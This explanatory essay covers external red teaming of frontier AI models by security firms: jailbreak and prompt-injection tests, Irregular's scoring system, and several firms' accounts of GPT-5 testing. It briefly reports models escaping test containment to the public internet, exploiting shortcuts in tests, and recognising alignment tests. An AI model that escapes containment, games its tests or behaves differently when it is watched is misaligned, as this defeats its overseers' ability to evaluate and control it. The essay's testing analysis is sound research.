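# Outside cybersecurity firms as adversarial testers of frontier AI models: what they add and where they fall short

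## What an outside security firm is hired to do

Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. The name comes from war games in which American military planners pitted a "red" enemy team against their own "blue" one. Computer security professionals borrowed it for exercises in which hackers try to break into a company's network with its permission, and AI developers later borrowed it for tests of their models. OpenAI has brought in outsiders for such tests since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

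Outside testers are organizations that test models they did not develop, such as security firms, non-profits and government institutes. The security firms are a small group, and a few of them, such as Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) and Gray Swan, work for several competing developers. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

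"Experts red-teamed the model" can mean different things, though. Participants at a December 2024 workshop on AI testing, held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods and that the field had no best practices for it. People often use the term interchangeably with measuring what a model can do. OpenAI's own usage shifted within a year. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) applied the term to almost any probing by outside experts, whether to discover new risks, stress-test protections or get an independent opinion. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* used the term only for stress tests of specific safeguards, and listed outside capability evaluations, reviews of the company's methods and expert probing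 as separate activities.

### The model as attacker and the model as target

In a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, the model is the attacker. A common format is the capture-the-flag task, a hacking exercise in which the attacker must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated system. Testers often switch off the model's safeguards, because a refusal reveals little about how well the model can hack. OpenAI (2026) gave this reason for lowering safeguards in some of its outside cyber tests, and added that such configurations do not show how its models ordinarily behave in public use.

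In a safeguard test, people or automated programs attack the model and try to make its protections fail. Those protections include the model's training to refuse and separate filters that monitor the conversation. Testers usually use a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help it is meant to refuse. They report the share of attacks that succeed, called the attack success rate. This rate depends on which attacks they chose, how many attempts they made and what they counted as success.

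Outside firms are also hired to test the security of products that contain a model. A model with access to a browser, a mailbox and a company's files gives attackers new ways in. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads to make it act against its user. Ordinary software flaws matter too. In September 2025 OpenAI described how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, had attacked its ChatGPT Agent product and found two new vulnerabilities. CAISI's chain of attacks worked about half the time. Testing the model on its own would probably have missed this, because the weakness lay partly in the software around it.

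A good result on one of these objects is weak evidence about the others. A model's hacking skill and the strength of its safeguards can vary independently. The danger of misuse depends on both, so CSET suggested that a test of guardrails should perhaps always include the same model without guardrails for comparison.

### Testing something that answers differently each time

In a conventional penetration test, a tester tries to break into software or a network, and mostly looks for flaws that can be reproduced reliably. If a malformed request opens a customer database today, the same request will normally open it tomorrow. The tester writes down the steps, and the owner's engineers follow them, fix the code and try the request again. A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so an attack that fails nineteen times may work on the twentieth even if nothing has changed. The tester's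 finding is therefore how often the attack works.

Suppose a jailbreak works on a share $p$ of tries. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 1%, that comes to about 10% for ten tries, 63% for a hundred and 95% for three hundred. A tester who stops at ten will most likely report that the protection held, while an attacker with a script and some patience will get through. (Real attackers also learn from each refusal, so the assumption of independence probably flatters the defence.)

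Published figures therefore need to include the number of attempts. One example is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document published with the model that includes its safety test results. In one jailbreak test, OpenAI allowed the attacker $n$ attempts and counted the model as passing only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. The card also gives Gray Swan's prompt-injection results: an estimated 8.5% chance of at least one successful attack within 15 attempts for Astra, and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts are independent, the average rate for a single attempt on Astra could be as low as 0.6%, so quoting either Astra figure without the number of attempts would badly mislead readers.

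Scores for hacking ability have the same problem. They depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort used to bring out a model's full ability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyber test in which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) let models process 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) instead of 10 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still climbing at the larger budget, so the final score is a lower bound on what the models could do.

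A database server also runs the same code during an inspection as on any other day, but a model may behave differently when it is being tested. OpenAI's playbook includes a test of GPT-5.5 by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in models. Apollo set up conditions in which a high score might lead to the model being blocked from release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in its written reasoning that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples.

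Repair is also harder, because there is rarely a single faulty line to change. The developer retrains the model or adds a filter, and a reworded attack may get past either. All this worsens a limit that red teaming has always had. As CSET points out, it can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does.

### From scope to system card

Judging by OpenAI's published accounts, an engagement begins with setting its scope. Ahmad and colleagues recommended starting from open questions about the model and from a threat model (a statement of who might do what harm to whom). The developer's own staff usually set the first priorities, because they have seen the early results, and the outside testers then narrow or widen them. For a hacking test, the two sides must also agree on the evaluation environment (the machines, network and instructions used for the test) and on containment,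 the measures that keep the model's actions inside that environment. They need to settle which machines the model may attack, whether it gets internet access, and what would make the tester stop a run. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would review how it settles these points with its testers, after models under test had reached the public internet and gone beyond the intended boundaries.

The tester then signs a non-disclosure agreement, which gives it access to confidential information and normally gives the developer a right to review what it publishes. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how capable models are at long tasks, opened its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text.

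The firm then gets access to an unreleased version of the model. Developers save snapshots of a model during training, called checkpoints. An early checkpoint lets the tester see the model's raw ability before the developer adds protections, but Ahmad and colleagues warned that the results may be obsolete by the time of release. OpenAI supplied both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates for its o3 model, according to its answer in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Testers in cybersecurity and biology may also receive a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request, however harmful. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding tool for the tests.

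Test runs are often short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by miclchen, lists two weeks for METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and eight days for the work of SecureBio, a biosecurity group, on GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In that time the testers have to connect the model to a harness (the software that gives it tools, memory and retries), run each task repeatedly and review what happened. This review can change the result. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

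The tester then reports to the developer. For red teaming, Ahmad and colleagues described a fairly fixed format: the prompt and the model's response, the type of harm, a risk level and notes on how the tester arrived at it. OpenAI turns some of these records into automated tests that it can easily rerun on later models. If the findings are serious, the developer changes its safeguards and ideally the tester attacks again, but this retest doesn't always happen. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that worked across all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testing confirmed the fix, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that UK AISI was unable to verify the final configuration. The evidence that the released version was safe from this attack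 therefore came from OpenAI.

The public summary of a firm's work is brief. OpenAI's system card covers Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra in four short paragraphs, a little over 200 words in a very long document. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and had no success against fully hardened targets. The card also mentions "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) affecting browsers. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's own longer account, includes a qualification that the card lacks. The firm had disabled a protective layer in the browser, so the exploit it described would not by itself take over the browser under ordinary settings.

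Astra solved 9 of 10 long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%, but neither text gives the number of attempts or the token budget. OpenAI's own playbook, from about three months earlier, lists both among the details that evaluation standards should require, subject to security and confidentiality concerns.

### Who does the testing

In-house teams have the earliest access to a model, know how their colleagues built it, and have computing infrastructure that few outsiders can match. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its openly downloadable gpt-oss models could become if someone retrained them for harm. It did the retraining itself and asked outside assessors to review the method, on the grounds that few organisations beyond the major labs could repeat the work.

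Security firms employ people who break into real systems for a living, and firms with several developers as clients can test competing models on the same tasks. Non-profits such as METR pursue their own research questions and publish measurements that stay comparable over time. For example, when METR changed its task suite and testing software, it re-evaluated models under the new setup. Government institutes such as UK AISI and CAISI can draw on the state's national-security expertise, which no private tester can buy.

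Depth of access varies as much within these groups as between them. More recently, OpenAI agreed to let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire work with internal material such as source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. None of the four is a cybersecurity firm.

### Why developers say they go outside

*Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, gives three reasons for using outside assessors. The Forum's members commission the tests, so the paper is best read as the buyers' view of them.

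One reason to hire an outside firm is to confirm the developer's claims. An assessor can rerun the developer's tests, check whether the tests measure what they are supposed to, or examine the whole argument from the results to the decision to release. Rerunning the tests may require a nearly identical model and full documentation of the original procedure, which the Forum conceded is often difficult to achieve. The randomness of the models also adds variation that nobody can remove.

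Another is independent method, in which the outsider chooses its own tests. Agreement between different approaches gives more confidence than one team's repeated success with its own. The Forum put adversarial testing in this category but cautioned that results depend heavily on the testers' skill and that even expert teams may miss a new kind of attack.

Finally, a developer may hire an outside firm for expertise its own staff lack, such as the ability to judge whether a model's exploit would work against a real company. The firm then works as an extension of the developer's staff and does not necessarily check the developer's claims.

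These are separate services, and a contract may cover only one of them. The Forum also acknowledged that few organisations can do the work rigorously and securely, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards. According to the two published accounts of its work on Astra, Irregular brought an independent method, using its own task suites, and expertise in real exploits. Neither account mentions any check of OpenAI's own scores.

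## Irregular's hacking tests for several competing developers

Irregular tests the hacking abilities of AI models for competing developers. It started in 2023 as Pattern Labs, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In September, Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million in a round led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. The chief executive of the cloud-security company Wiz was among the individual investors. Irregular described its annual revenue only as "millions", so the round probably equaled several years of revenue at that rate.

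Irregular's two confirmed clients among the large developers are OpenAI and Anthropic. Its *Publications*, a dated list of its research, includes 2025 tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, and of OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI calls the firm one of its external cybersecurity testing partners. According to the funding announcement, Google DeepMind researchers cited Irregular in a paper, but a citation is weak evidence of a contract.

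Irregular claims that Anthropic and the UK government use SOLVE, its system for scoring the difficulty of hacking tasks. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* repeats this, but Sequoia is a lead investor in Irregular, not an independent source. Besides its testing work with Anthropic, Irregular co-wrote a paper with the company on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and user data.

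### How Irregular builds a test

The first cyber tests of language models were multiple-choice questions. Testers then borrowed tasks from hacking competitions, which were harder but often unrealistic, as Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* recounts. Irregular now has three suites, which differ mainly in how much of an attack the model must work out for itself:

- Atomic Challenges are single, well-defined tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a program or acting without alerting monitoring software. In its exploitation tasks Irregular tries to close off other routes to the goal, such as logging in with a stolen password, so that a success reflects the skill in question.
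- CyScenarioBench consists of long operations with many steps.
- FrontierCyber uses real phones, databases and other software in which nobody has planted a flaw.

A scenario test starts from a threat. In Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company described one such test in unusual detail. The threat was a malicious employee at a medium-sized company who wants sensitive data from a production database, meaning one in live use. Irregular's own threat analysts and its partners had both picked this out as an important risk. Engineers then invented a company, gave it a name and simulated its network. They gave the model the target's name, its addresses inside the simulation and an objective. To succeed, the model had to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys (files that prove a user's identity to a server), extract the data and try to avoid detection. A run can last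 hundreds of turns. (A mistake in setting up this scenario led to one of the firm's containment failures in 2026.)

Before a release, Irregular typically runs at least thousands of these simulations, varying the parameters to cover different threats. It tests the model due for release and at least one baseline model. The baseline matters because nobody knows exactly how hard a new scenario is. If a scenario is easier than its designers thought, both models will score too high, but the gap between them is still informative. The usual turnaround is about 48 to 72 hours.

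Running a test many times also reveals attacks that rarely work. In December 2025 Irregular began promoting a measure called Expected Cost per Success, arguing that a low success rate can look reassuring even when attackers can afford repeated attempts. If one attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, independent attempts cost $c/p$ per success on average. An attack that works 2% of the time at $5 a try therefore costs about $250 per success, which wouldn't deter many criminals.

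### How SOLVE scores a task

The number of tasks a model solves means little unless we know how hard they were. Competition organisers usually label their tasks "easy" or "hard", or assign points, but one competition's "hard" may be another's "medium". The alternative is to measure difficulty by how many people solve a task, or how quickly. That requires a competition for every new task, and the times also depend on which teams entered, what they chose to work on first and their time zones.

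SOLVE stands for Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* (2025) presented it as a structured way of making a judgement and explicitly not as an objective measure. Someone who already knows the solution answers a fixed set of questions about the task, and formulas turn the answers into a number from 0 to 10. The questions fall into four components:

| Component | What the scorer judges |
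|---|---|
| Code analysis | How hard it is to make the code readable and understand it, how long it is, and how much of it an attacker can reach |
| Vulnerability discovery | How complicated the flaw or chain of flaws is, how many types of bug it involves, and whether it sits in one function or arises between several programs |
| Exploit development | How hard the core of the attack is to write, how many techniques it needs, and how hard it is to deliver |
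| Expert knowledge | How much specialist knowledge the task needs, for example in cryptography |

Each component gets its own score from 0 to 10. The overall score is a "smooth maximum" of the four, so it stays close to the score of the hardest component. Irregular considers tasks below 4 easy enough for a newcomer to security research. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 call for an experienced researcher, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 for an expert, and scores of 9.0 or higher for the best in the field.

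Irregular put the exact formulas in a separate specification, but it later printed a combining formula in Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* (2026), which extends the system to whole operations. For $n$ scores $c_1, \dots, c_n$ it is

$$S = \ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{c_i} - (n-1)\right)$$

Each extra point on a component multiplies its weight by about 2.7, so the highest score dominates. Subtracting $n-1$ ensures that a component with a score of zero adds nothing. Two components at 3.0 and 1.9 give 3.2, for example, and two at 3.0 give 3.7. An earlier announcement of SOLVE+ by Irregular stated that it combines scores in the same way as the original SOLVE, so the formula should also work for a simple SOLVE task. (It can go above 10, where the original scale stops, so the original may treat the very top of the range differently.)

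Suppose a training course includes a number-guessing game of 60 lines, and players can read its code. The game derives its secret number from the time at which it starts. A player who spots this can work out the number, and the game then prints the flag. A scorer might give it 1 for code analysis, because the program is short and readable. Vulnerability discovery might get 2, since there is one flaw of a well-known type in one place. Exploit development might also get 2, for a short script that calculates the number, and expert knowledge 1. The result is

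$$S = \ln(e^1 + e^2 + e^2 + e^1 - 3) \approx 2.8$$

which makes the game an easy task. A stricter scorer who added a point to each of the two middle components would get 3.8, still just within the easy range. If players instead received a long program with its code deliberately scrambled, code analysis might rise to 6. The overall score would then be about 6.0, even though the flaw itself is the same.

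Irregular checked SOLVE against DownUnderCTF 2023, a competition organised by Australian university societies, with 2,073 registered teams. SOLVE scores for 16 of the tasks explained about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved a task and 72% of the variation in how long the fastest team took (both on logarithmic scales). This is a good fit, since the two competition measures agreed with each other only to about 88%. But Irregular chose the 16 tasks itself, and SOLVE did about as well as the difficulty labels the task authors had already written.

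The check also looked at difficulty for people, and Irregular acknowledged that it is unclear, even in theory, whether the same things are hard for models. This could matter in my example, since a 50,000-line program is tiring for a person to read but much less of a problem for a machine. Different experts may also give the same task different scores. A scorer has to know the flaw to judge how hard it is to find, which limits SOLVE to tasks with a known solution.

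For SOLVE+, Irregular added four abilities that a real intruder needs: reconnaissance, staying hidden, deceiving people, and planning. Its scorers rate each step of an operation separately, combine the ratings with the same formula, and then add as many as two points for planning. Irregular tried this on a published ten-step imitation of operations by APT29, an espionage group that many attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step scored 3.4, which is within a newcomer's ability, but the whole operation scored 5.4, which calls for an experienced attacker.

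### What Irregular found

Irregular has published few details of its results for Anthropic. In July 2025, it announced that it had tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on 48 challenges covering web exploitation, cryptography, attacks on compiled programs, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and network attacks. Irregular reported significant improvements over earlier Claude models, but its announcement gives no success rates and refers readers to Anthropic's model card. In December 2025, Irregular reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex had strong results on well-defined technical tasks and limitations in multi-stage operations.

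The figures for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, are much fuller. This table combines the numbers in OpenAI's system card with those in the longer account by Irregular:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | none | none |
| CyScenarioBench, 10 scenarios solved at least once | 6 | 9 |
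| CyScenarioBench, average success rate | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once. Because it had perfect averages in the other two areas, the two tasks it never solved must have been evasion tasks. Evasion is the only skill in the table that barely changed between the models. This could help a developer decide where to rely on monitoring, although 22 tasks are very little evidence for that decision.

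Irregular also estimated that Astra's cost per successful solution was roughly a third of Sol's, assuming that both models cost the same per token. By the Expected Cost per Success measure, this makes Astra more dangerous even on tasks that Sol could already do.

Sol did slightly better on FrontierCyber's Hard challenges than on its Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. If the bands measured difficulty for models, success rates should fall from one band to the next. The two models can still be compared, since both faced the same 226 challenges, but "39% on Hard" is difficult to interpret.

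### Are the results comparable across developers?

The best argument for a shared tester is that developers' own results are hard to compare, because each company picks its own tasks, tools and token budgets. An outside firm can give every company's model the same tasks under the same conditions, which a developer could not easily do with a rival's unreleased model.

According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, each challenge in the company's newest suite fixes three things for every model: the system under attack, the objective, and the starting conditions, which include access, tools and the time or token budget. The model can choose its own route, but it succeeds only if it recovers a hidden value that becomes visible when it meets the objective.

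Even so, Irregular insists that models be compared on the same dated version of the suite and at the same time. It gives June and September runs as an example of results that are not comparable. Software makers patch flaws and researchers publish new ones, so a challenge that required a real discovery in June may be solvable from memory in September. Since developers rarely release models in the same week, a fair comparison between a Claude and a GPT model requires rerunning the older one.

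Irregular did make such a comparison for Astra, but its published account compares Astra only with another OpenAI model. Irregular wrote that Astra solved a scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before, which leaves open whether another company's model had and suggests that the firm knows more than it has disclosed. Irregular could probably rank the developers' models, but outsiders can't do so from what it has published.

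They can't make up for this by comparing older results either. Irregular tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on 48 challenges in five areas, whereas Astra's Atomic suite, one of three, had 22 challenges in three areas. Most of the tasks are sensibly kept private, because published tasks soon end up in training data. So far, the public benefit of a common tester is small and mainly limited to before-and-after comparisons within one company. If its clients agreed, Irregular could fix much of this by publishing yearly results for several developers' models on one dated suite.

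### Can one client's test protect another?

A shared tester might also see new kinds of attack sooner. In early FrontierCyber runs, one model tried to get into a phone through its voice assistant. Irregular also reported measurable jumps in ability between successive generations of models from independent families. A team inside one company would see only its own model family, and might mistake an industry-wide trend for a peculiarity of that family.

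But confidentiality limits what the firm can do with such knowledge. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. The terms treat the tester's own work product as confidential information, which the tester may use only to perform services for OpenAI or for non-commercial research that OpenAI approves. Read literally, this would stop a tester who discovers a new attack pattern with an unreleased OpenAI model from using it to build a test for Anthropic. OpenAI called the excerpts illustrative and did not name the firms that signed the agreements, so Irregular's contract may differ.

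The same terms exempt information that the tester already rightfully had or that has become public. A firm can therefore reuse its existing test suite with other clients, while new findings are supposed to stay with the client that paid for them. I expect this boundary to be hard to maintain in practice, because a researcher who has seen a surprising attack will remember it and may well write a similar task next month without copying anything. This informal spread of ideas is probably most of what a shared tester adds, and no client can verify how much of it happens.

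Flaws in other companies' software are easier to share. According to its December 2025 notice, Irregular disclosed three previously unknown vulnerabilities that its tests found in the programs Soft Serve and QuickJS, and they were fixed. The firm is also reporting the vulnerabilities that Astra found. Reporting these flaws helps everyone who uses the software, whichever developer's model found them.

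Mistakes spread through a shared tester as well, as when one faulty scenario affected several of Irregular's clients in 2026.

### What fits into three days

A turnaround of 48 to 72 hours leaves little time for people to review the runs. Irregular's staff can read only a small part of the record, because there are thousands of runs and each may last hundreds of turns. Irregular has promised much more manual review, but it also noted that standard monitoring tools flag most of a model's legitimate activity in a hacking test as suspicious.

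Other testers have similar complaints. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some described getting days with a model where they used to get weeks. Researchers often share a single access point with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed this to the voluntary arrangement, under which testers have to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access.

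According to the Astra card, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In tests by OpenAI's own experts, however, Astra worked on a browser for 29 hours and produced a working attack on a version that lacked some production protections. The experts then asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke into a hardened operating-system kernel (the core that controls the rest of the system) within 12 hours. The experts supervised for safety but gave no technical ideas.

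Those 41 hours on the browser would take up most of a 48-hour test. OpenAI also gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the problem), whereas Irregular tested without public internet access. Neither company published how long Irregular had, and they may not mean the same thing by "hardened", so I wouldn't attribute the whole difference to time. Still, OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber capability is about attacks on hardened targets, and Irregular's result was only a lower bound on that ability. The decisive evidence came from OpenAI.

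### The cost of harder tests

Tests also become less informative as models improve. On Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, the best scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Once the leading models solve nearly every task, a test can still confirm that a model has reached a certain level but can't show how far above it the model is. Astra has now reached that point in two of the three areas in Irregular's Atomic suite.

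Models' memory of published flaws makes this worse. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test that asks models to exploit known flaws in a browser component, even at the lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that one. Attackers would value this skill, but it is different from discovering new flaws.

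The obvious remedy is to test models on unpublished flaws, but these are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a "hard mode" version of a popular benchmark built on serious unpublished vulnerabilities. He said his team would have to buy them on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, 22 tasks would cost $1.1 million to $2.2 million, excluding computing and staff. The prices are one prospective buyer's estimate, but even half that total would be a lot for a small firm.

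A tester that buys a flaw must also decide whether to report it to the software's maker. Once the maker can fix the flaw, the task soon loses its value as a test of discovery, but keeping the flaw secret leaves everyone who uses the software exposed. One frontier developer suggested to Canal that its model could instead search for new vulnerabilities on the open internet. That would save the purchase price, but the test would no longer be contained.

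FrontierCyber lets Irregular test models without buying flaws on the exploit market. The firm sets up real, current systems in its own laboratory and leaves the model to find the flaws. It still has to pay for racks of phones and routers, equipment to reset them after every run, and experts to examine partial successes, and it has to keep replacing challenges as vendors fix what the models find.

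The drawback is that SOLVE can't score the difficulty of a task whose solution nobody knows, so Irregular has to predict it from signs such as the programming language, how closely other researchers have already examined the code, and how many protections are in place. It revises its estimates after seeing what the models did. The odd pattern in the Astra results suggests that the predictions are still poor, at least as a guide to what is hard for models.

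When Irregular introduced SOLVE, it wanted to report results such as a model consistently solving tasks at level 3, struggling at level 5 and failing at level 7. Astra solved 52 more challenges than Sol, which is good evidence of a large improvement. But Irregular's published figures don't show the level at which Astra starts to fail, apart from the seven Elite challenges that neither model solved.

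## One model, several outside testers: GPT-5 in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and security firms soon published very different accounts of it. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, had tested the model's hacking ability for OpenAI before the release and described it as smarter than earlier models but not yet a dependable attacker. XBOW, which sells automated penetration tests, was far more impressed. In *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, De Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported that GPT-5 was the best model their company's hacking software had ever used.

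Two other firms attacked the safeguards. *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025), published by the testing company SPLX the day after the release, called the unprotected model "nearly unusable for enterprise". *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling* (Jordà, 2025), published the same day, described a successful jailbreak by the security firm NeuralTrust.

The four tests had little in common except the name of the model:

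| | Pattern Labs (Irregular) | XBOW | SPLX | NeuralTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Hacking ability | Hacking ability | Safeguards and business use | Safeguards |
| Version | GPT-5 before release | GPT-5, exact version not given | GPT-5, exact version not given | gpt-5-chat |
| Access | Arranged with OpenAI | No special access mentioned | No special access mentioned | No special access mentioned |
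| Tools | Its own private challenges | Its own team of agents with hacking tools | Its own automated attack platform | None, a person typed the attack |
| Attempts | Not given in its account | One run in the main comparison | Over 1,000 scenarios per set-up, tries per scenario not given | One objective, number of tries not given |
| Success | Not defined in its account | An exploit that passes XBOW's automatic check | A score out of 100, pass mark not given | One harmful answer |
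| Business | Tests models for developers | Sells penetration tests | Sells attack simulation, prompt hardening and filters | Promotes red teaming and a filtering gateway |

OpenAI later said that its outside cyber testers had worked with GPT-5 both with and without safeguards, an option that testers of the public version did not have.

### Hacking alone and inside XBOW's software

Irregular's own account of its test gives no success rates and refers readers to four pages of OpenAI's system card. The firm found that GPT-5 planned multi-step attacks better than earlier models and carried them out more precisely. But the model sometimes identified the right path and didn't take it, either because it judged that the path wouldn't work or because it pursued a simpler idea that led nowhere.

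The results of OpenAI's internal tests were similarly modest. De Moor and Ziegler quote the system card's finding that the "thinking" version of GPT-5 did about as well as o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, on capture-the-flag tasks. It also solved none of the simulated networks without help, even at the easy level. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 did not reach its threshold for High cyber risk.

XBOW ran GPT-5 inside a system of purpose-built tools and coordinated agents. Human testers use browsers and traffic-inspection programs that language models find hard to operate, so XBOW built replacements with simpler inputs and outputs. Several agents, each specialising in one class of vulnerability, examine a target repeatedly from different angles. A coordinator decides which leads to follow and tracks what the agents have learned, and separate programs called validators check each exploit before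 XBOW reports it. This set-up might well compensate when a model finds the right path and then abandons it, although XBOW did not test that weakness.

XBOW compared GPT-5 with its previous best engine, a combination of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models. On XBOW's internal benchmark, the pass rate rose from 55% to 79%. The median number of steps needed to write an exploit fell from 24 to 17. In tests for flaws that let an attacker read files, 18% of the old engine's reports were false, while GPT-5 made no false reports and found almost twice as many flaws. XBOW also repeated a short public demonstration on live targets from HackerOne, a platform through which companies invite hackers to look for weaknesses. The GPT-5 agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

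In another comparison, a single run of the GPT-5 agent found 70% of the vulnerabilities that the old set-up had found, while the old set-up found 23% of those on GPT-5's list. If each list came from one run, both percentages would describe the same overlap, and GPT-5's list would be about three times as long ($0.70/0.23 \approx 3$). XBOW did not explain how it compiled the lists, so this is only a rough estimate. The benchmark gain was a factor of 1.4, so the "doubling" in the title has to come from the other comparisons.

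De Moor and Ziegler attributed the gap between OpenAI's results and theirs to XBOW's platform. Their published data don't show this directly, because XBOW changed only the model. To measure the platform's effect, XBOW would have to run GPT-5 on the same tasks with and without it. A passing remark that XBOW had got little benefit from o3 is better evidence. GPT-5 was XBOW's biggest improvement so far, yet OpenAI's tests had rated the two models about equal, so XBOW's tests picked up a large difference that OpenAI's had missed. Some of this could be due to the tasks, since the flaws XBOW lists are mostly typical of web applications.

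XBOW also had a commercial reason to stress the contrast, because a model that looks ordinary by itself and excellent inside XBOW's product is good advertising for the product. But the firm said it was not disputing OpenAI's assessment, and OpenAI had warned in the card that its results were probably lower bounds, because better tools and elicitation could raise them substantially.

### How testers miss a dangerous ability

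Small improvements in elicitation can have large effects on long tasks. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. It will complete the whole attack in about 11% of runs ($0.8^{10}$). Now suppose the software around the model notices a failed step and lets the model try it once more. If the tries are independent, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole attack about 66% of the time ($0.96^{10}$). Two testers with different software could therefore report very different success rates for the same model.

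A false negative is a dangerous ability that exists but that a test fails to detect. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, traced the problem to three things that developers often ration: access to the model, information about it, and time. They proposed three levels of access, which they matched to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI:

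| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: testers send inputs and read outputs | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | Minor updates and models that pose low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: testers also see some internal signals and can train the model further on their own data | Substantial, such as the methods and sample sizes of the developer's tests | Models with a significant jump in ability |
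| AL3 | White-box: testers see all the internal calculations and can change the objective of further training | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

Each level of access removes some causes of false negatives. With black-box access, testers can try only a tiny share of all possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on which prompts they choose. With grey-box access, they can see the probability the model assigned to each possible word, which gives a more precise estimate of how often it would succeed than counting successes in a limited sample. Further training can also bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't. With white-box access, testers can change the model's internal calculations and sometimes uncover behaviour that prompting alone would not reveal.

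In this scheme, early checkpoints, helpful-only models and a view of the model's raw reasoning still count as black-box access. Based on OpenAI's description, GPT-5's outside cyber testers therefore had a generous form of black-box access. OpenAI also shared selected results from its own tests, which is more information than the public would get.

Testers need time partly to build tools. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only one week. With three weeks or less, they argue, testers usually can't design new methods, build software around the model or rerun failed tests. XBOW didn't face this problem because it already had its platform and only needed to change the underlying model.

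XBOW's result also suggests a limit to the proposed access levels. They describe what a developer grants, but XBOW's advantage came from its own software. A firm with AL3 access and poor hacking tools could still miss what XBOW found, and XBOW mentioned no special access. For cyber tests, describing the tester's software is probably as important as stating the access level.

Deeper access also gives a tester with several clients more knowledge to carry from one to another, but Charnock and colleagues think technical limits, contracts and on-site work can probably keep such risks manageable.

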